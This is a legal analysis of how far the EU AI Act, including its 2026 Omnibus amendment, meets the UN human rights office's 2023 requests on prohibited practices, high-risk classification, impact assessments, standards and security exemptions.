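The reasons given in recital 44 support a wider ban. The recital cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which is as true of customers as of employees. The ban covers workplaces and schools because of the imbalance of power there, but a suspect in a police interview or an asylum seeker at a border has even less power than most employees. The Act partly meets this request too, because it gives OHCHR the ban it wanted in two important settings.

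### Individual crime prediction

OHCHR asked for a ban on "individualized crime prediction tools". The Parliament proposed a ban that also covered predictions about places. The Council preferred to treat individual prediction by the police as high-risk.

Article 5(1)(d) prohibits systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence, but only if they rely "solely" on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, where that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

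The Commission presumes that it is unlawful for a police force to score every resident's risk of terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It takes the same view of a tool that rates children as likely offenders because a brother or friend has a high score. But if a force suspects two people of planning an armed robbery because they have been trying to buy guns on the dark web, it may use AI to help assess them.

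The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a developer could add one more piece of data to a profile and say that the prediction no longer rests on profiling alone. The Commission tries to close it by requiring any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". But when a judge is already dealing with a person accused of a serious offence, the Commission also accepts a tool that helps the judge decide on pretrial detention using factors such as age group, income and employment status, even though the tool could still count poverty against the defendant.

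Other predictions fall outside the ban. The police may forecast which districts will have more burglaries, but they may not score a man as a likely burglar just because he lives in one of them. The ban also doesn't cover predictions of minor administrative offences or a company's profiling of customers to protect its own business.

The Act only partly meets OHCHR's 2023 request for a ban on predictive policing tools. Its prohibition is closer to OHCHR's 2021 position that a prediction alone should never give the police reasonable suspicion.

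### Untargeted scraping of facial images

The Act's ban on scraping facial images is worded almost the same as the one the Office supported. The Office backed a ban on "untargeted scraping tools to build or expand facial recognition databases", and Article 5(1)(e) prohibits AI systems that create or expand such databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The Parliament, but not the Council, had proposed this ban. The ban contains no exception for the police.

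The European Commission considers that the scraping banned by the AI Act already had no legal basis under EU data protection law, so the ban is a limited change. It adds the Act's fines and makes it unlawful to sell the tools as well as to use them.

Article 5 allows a company to keep a facial recognition database it had before February 2025, as long as it does not use untargeted AI-based scraping to add to it. Data protection law still applies. The ban also does not cover voice recordings or searches for particular people. A developer cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until the database covers everyone, because the Commission would treat the result as untargeted. These limits on the ban hardly affect what OHCHR asked for, so the Act meets the request.

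### The five requests and the adopted rules

From 2 December 2026, article 5 also prohibits "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The EU added this ban through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. OHCHR had not requested it in the letter.

| Practice | OHCHR's request in 2023 | Adopted rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Strict limits, or prohibition "as appropriate"; welcome for the Parliament's position | Ban on live police use with three exceptions; authorisation rules for recorded footage | Partly met |
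| Biometric categorisation | Ban on sorting by skin colour, gender or other protected characteristics | Ban on inferring race, beliefs, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics, but not gender | Partly met |
| Emotion inference | Ban without limits on setting | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
| Individual crime prediction | Ban on the tools | Ban on predictions based solely on profiling or personal traits | Partly met |
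| Untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban on tools that build or expand face recognition databases | Ban in nearly the same words | Met |

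## How far do the high-risk rules and exemptions meet the Office's requests?

Beyond the prohibitions, OHCHR got part of what it asked for on fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs), technical standards and policing, but little on the classification of high-risk systems and almost nothing on national security. Most of these rules have not yet been tested in practice because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

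### Companies that classify their own systems

OHCHR wanted every system that carries significant risks for human rights to count as high-risk. It objected to a proposal that would let companies decide for themselves that their products were not high-risk. In the annex to Türk's letter, it warned that the proposal would create legal uncertainty and weaken enforcement and accountability.

The Commission's 2021 draft offered no such choice. Any system with a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, was high-risk. The Council and the Parliament both added the option, according to a rights groups' statement published by Amnesty International (2023). So OHCHR disagreed with the Parliament on this too.

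The option survived. Under article 6(3) and (4), which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, a provider goes through these steps:

1. **Purpose.** If the system's purpose is in Annex III, the system is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
2. **Profiling.** A system that profiles people is always high-risk. In EU law, profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their performance at work or their reliability.
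3. **Conditions.** A system that does no profiling can be exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare the ground for an assessment.
4. **Records.** Before selling the system, the provider must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database under article 49(2). National authorities can demand the documents.

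Suppose a company sells employers software with three functions. One converts CVs into a single format, one flags applicants who lack a required driving licence, and one ranks applicants by suitability. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company would need an exemption to avoid the high-risk rules.

The converter, sold alone, would probably qualify as a narrow procedural task. The ranking function could not, because scoring people's suitability for a job is profiling, even if a human recruiter makes the final choice. The licence check is harder to classify. The company could call it preparatory, but if employers reject every flagged applicant without reading the application, the check determines whose applications they read.

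The company could not exempt the whole package on the basis of the converter. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on classification rule out an exemption for any part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The draft also calls for a narrow reading of the four conditions. The Commission should have published its guidelines by 2 February 2026, but its consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

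If the company wrongly exempted its ranking function, a regulator could step in. Article 80, in the full text of the Act that Radel-Cormann reproduces, requires national regulators to evaluate a system when they have sufficient reason to think the provider has misclassified it. They can order the provider to comply, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. But OHCHR's warning about enforcement still applies, because someone has to suspect the misclassification first. Employers must tell applicants when a high-risk system helps to decide about them, but a wrongly exempted system escapes that duty too, so the people it harms may never learn that it exists.

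The best argument for the exemption is that, under the Commission's original draft, a tool that only reformats CVs would have carried the same duties as one that ranks people. The technology companies' association DOT Europe (2023) wanted a wider exemption, in which profiling would count as high-risk only if it had significant legal effects on individuals. The negotiators did not add that limit, so the profiling rule, the strictest part of article 6(3), covers many of the tools that worried OHCHR most.

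The Act adopts the Office's view that the test of risk should include human rights as well as technical safety. But despite the Office's main objection, it lets companies make the first decision on whether a system is high-risk. Regulators check that decision only afterwards, if at all.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

In a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), a deployer describes in writing how a high-risk system may affect people's rights. OHCHR regards such assessments as a core part of human rights due diligence and cited its own work with leading AI companies as proof that they are feasible. The table compares the Office's criteria with the European Commission's *Article 27* and the registration rules in its *Annex VIII*.

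| OHCHR's criterion | Adopted rule |
|---|---|
| Public and private deployers | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Whole life cycle | Assessment before first use; updates when the deployer considers that something has changed |
| Clear parameters | Six headings, including the people affected, the risks to them, human oversight and complaints |
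| Transparency about results | Public authorities file a summary in the EU database; other deployers only notify the regulator |
| Participation of affected people | No duty |
| Independent public authorities | The regulator receives the results but does not have to approve them |

Most private companies have no duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives a bank that uses a CV-screening tool as an example of a deployer. That bank would need an FRIA before using AI to assess whether customers can repay a loan, but not before using it to screen job applicants. A city council would need one before using the same screening tool.

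The required contents of the assessment are also limited. A deployer must describe the risks and how it plans to deal with them, but it does not have to show that using the system is necessary or proportionate, which article 17 of the Covenant would require a public authority to show. Article 27 does not forbid a deployer from using the system after finding a serious risk. Recital 96 only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the affected groups.

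One practical argument for exempting most companies from the fundamental rights impact assessment is that an employer that buys a finished product knows less about it than the provider, who must already manage risks to fundamental rights. Thousands of employers might also just copy the provider's documents into a form, and Article 27 already lets deployers rely on a provider's existing assessment. But only the employer knows how its recruiters use the rankings, so the provider cannot assess that use.

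National parliaments may be able to fill some of the gaps. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, treats article 27 as a minimum that member states may exceed in the public sector, whereas the duties on providers are the same across the EU. If that is right, a country could require its public authorities to consult the people affected or publish the full assessment. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that even the Act's list of 23 rights is too short to cover the harm AI can do.

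The AI Omnibus made FRIAs easier to write by letting deployers copy or refer to relevant parts of a data protection assessment. It also confirmed that equality bodies and other authorities that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documents through the regulator. This gives independent authorities a role after the assessment, while the Office wanted them involved in the assessment itself. The Act partly meets the Office's request, and meets it much better for public services than for private employers.

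### Technical standards

The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as effective human oversight, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write these standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

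The standard gains legal force once it is cited. Under article 40, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, a system that conforms to a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a regulator that disagrees has to prove its case. Providers can comply in other ways, but without this presumption.

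A standard on data quality could settle how thoroughly the company with the ranking software must check whether its training data disadvantages women. If the standard were too weak, a regulator would have to show that the company broke the law despite following the standard. This is why OHCHR called the standards bodies' role pivotal. It asked for free public access to standards and the documents behind them, a real chance for everyone to take part, judicial oversight, and material support for groups that lack money.

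#### Reading the standards

On 5 March 2024, four months after the letter, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of the access question. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know*, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because their legal effects make them part of EU law.

The European Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose a standard once the standard has been cited in the Official Journal, but argues that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It set out this position in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and had opened an inquiry after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

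This is a fair reading of the court's decision, but it means the public cannot see most of the work while there is still time to change the outcome. Disclosure also does not mean free publication. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a shop page, sells the first AI Act standard as a PDF.

#### Taking part in the drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory says a few large companies dominate the drafting. The Commission replies that industry expertise is essential, and cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both claims are hard to check because JTC 21's membership list does not give professional affiliations and the Commission's figure combines four very different groups. An "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients, so the campaigners want consultants to name their clients.

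The EU pays for outside groups to take part in setting standards. On average, it gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for their work on standards in all fields. It also funds an environmental body and Small Business Standards, which chairs the working group responsible for several of the main AI standards.

Funding for the kind of material support OHCHR requested grew between 2015 and 2023 under a 2012 regulation, so the Office's letter cannot have caused it. Of OHCHR's requests, this one had seemed the most likely to be one that only the Office had made. None of the four bodies is a human rights organisation, but some rights-based groups, including Equinet, take part in JTC 21, and the Commission has paid for separate projects to help civil society participate.

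In October 2025 the standards bodies made outside comments less useful. To make up for delays, they allowed drafts to skip the final formal vote after a successful public consultation. They hold comments from that consultation for the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The bodies call this exceptional and temporary, but for a rights group without a seat on the committee, the consultation may be the only chance to object before companies start relying on the text.

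#### Progress in 2026

The first standard, on quality management systems, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers a provider's internal procedures for complying with the Act, which is one of ten subjects on which the Commission had requested standards. The others include human oversight, data quality and accuracy.

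The Commission refused to accept an existing international standard on this subject, ISO/IEC 42001, because its purpose and concept of risk differ from the Act's. This is modest evidence that the Commission's review is more than a formality.

If a standard falls short, the Parliament or a member state can object and the Commission can withdraw the citation, but a rejected job applicant has no right to object. OHCHR's requests on standards are partly met. The public can obtain cited standards, and some outside groups receive money, but the drafting remains largely closed.

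### National security, policing and migration

OHCHR opposed exemptions for national security, law enforcement and border control because authorities in these fields already use AI widely, often against people in marginalised communities. It argued that intrusive powers require stronger safeguards.

#### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems from the Act where they serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor uses them. If an intelligence service ran live face recognition in a city square to find a suspected spy, neither the ban in article 5 nor the high-risk rules would apply. If the police then used the same system to look for a murder suspect, the Act would apply to that use.

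The governments base their argument on article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state alone. Recital 24 of the Act relies on the same article (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). On this view, the EU had no power to grant what OHCHR asked for.

The argument is strong for what a spy agency does itself, but weaker for the companies that supply it, because the EU ordinarily regulates the sale of products. The Court of Justice has also held that a government cannot take a measure outside EU law merely by invoking national security. A contributor to Verfassungsblog suggests that a future judgment could bring the exclusion into line with that case law, and notes that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. A government wanting to avoid the Act would have an incentive to blur the two.

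The Act covers systems with mixed uses because the exemption applies only to those used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, but OHCHR's objection otherwise failed. The Covenant still binds intelligence services, so a person under surveillance can rely on human rights law where the Act offers no protection.

#### Special rules for police and migration authorities

Police and migration authorities are not exempt. Many of their systems are high-risk, and they must carry out FRIAs. But the Act relaxes several duties for them:

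- **Registration.** They and their providers register in a non-public part of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, under the European Commission's *Article 49*. Police entries leave out the summary of the FRIA.
- **Urgent use.** In an emergency, police may start using a high-risk system that has not gone through the normal checks and request authorisation during or after its use.
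- **Double-checking.** Two people must normally confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. National law can drop this rule for police, border and asylum authorities if it considers the rule disproportionate.

Secrecy is justified in some cases, since a smuggler who knew which software a border force used, and where, might find a way round it. The case for withholding even a general summary of how a system affects asylum seekers' rights from the public seems weaker. A provider that exempts a police tool under article 6(3) does not have to enter in the register which condition it relies on, so the officials who can read the register may have to ask for it.

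The Act partly meets OHCHR's request on policing and migration, because it places duties on the authorities. But the Office wanted extra safeguards in these fields, and the Act gives the public fewer transparency safeguards there than in other fields.

### The AI Omnibus

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. They were delayed because standards, guidance and national regulators were not ready, according to the amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The standards bodies' delays therefore helped postpone the Act's protection for people, an effect on human rights that OHCHR's letter did not mention.

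The Commission had also wanted to delete the duty to register systems that providers consider exempt. Parliament and the Council kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the entry. A provider must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the countries where it sells the system. Statewatch's *Annex II* preserves the original list of required information. In the recruitment example, a journalist could learn from the entry that the company called its software "preparatory", but could not learn its reasons for doing so.

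The postponement could have a permanent effect because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system put on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly. The provider may also go on selling copies of it. The ranking software could go on sale in November 2027 and stay outside these rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those meant for private employers have no such deadline. The original Act had a similar rule, and the later date gives companies sixteen more months to benefit from it.

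Rights groups, including EDRi, opposed the Commission's proposal as a rollback of digital rights. In 2023 the joint Amnesty statement had demanded an end to self-classification. The amendment instead lets providers give less public explanation when they exempt themselves.

Others consider the regime too heavy. In the amendment's recitals, lawmakers acknowledge that compliance has cost more than they expected. The amendment gives businesses more time and offers smaller companies simpler paperwork. But it keeps the main duties, which some businesses opposed in 2023, and the strict rule on profiling that DOT Europe had tried to narrow.

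A delay is reasonable because a company cannot follow standards that do not exist. But the initial lack of standards does not justify leaving a product outside the rules indefinitely once they are ready.

OHCHR does not appear to have commented publicly on the AI Omnibus. Its May 2025 commentary on an EU "Omnibus" concerns a different proposal, on companies' human rights and environmental due diligence. In the 2023 letter, the Office called proposals to weaken or remove impact assessments "very concerning". The AI Omnibus keeps the assessments, but nobody has to carry one out under the Act before December 2027.
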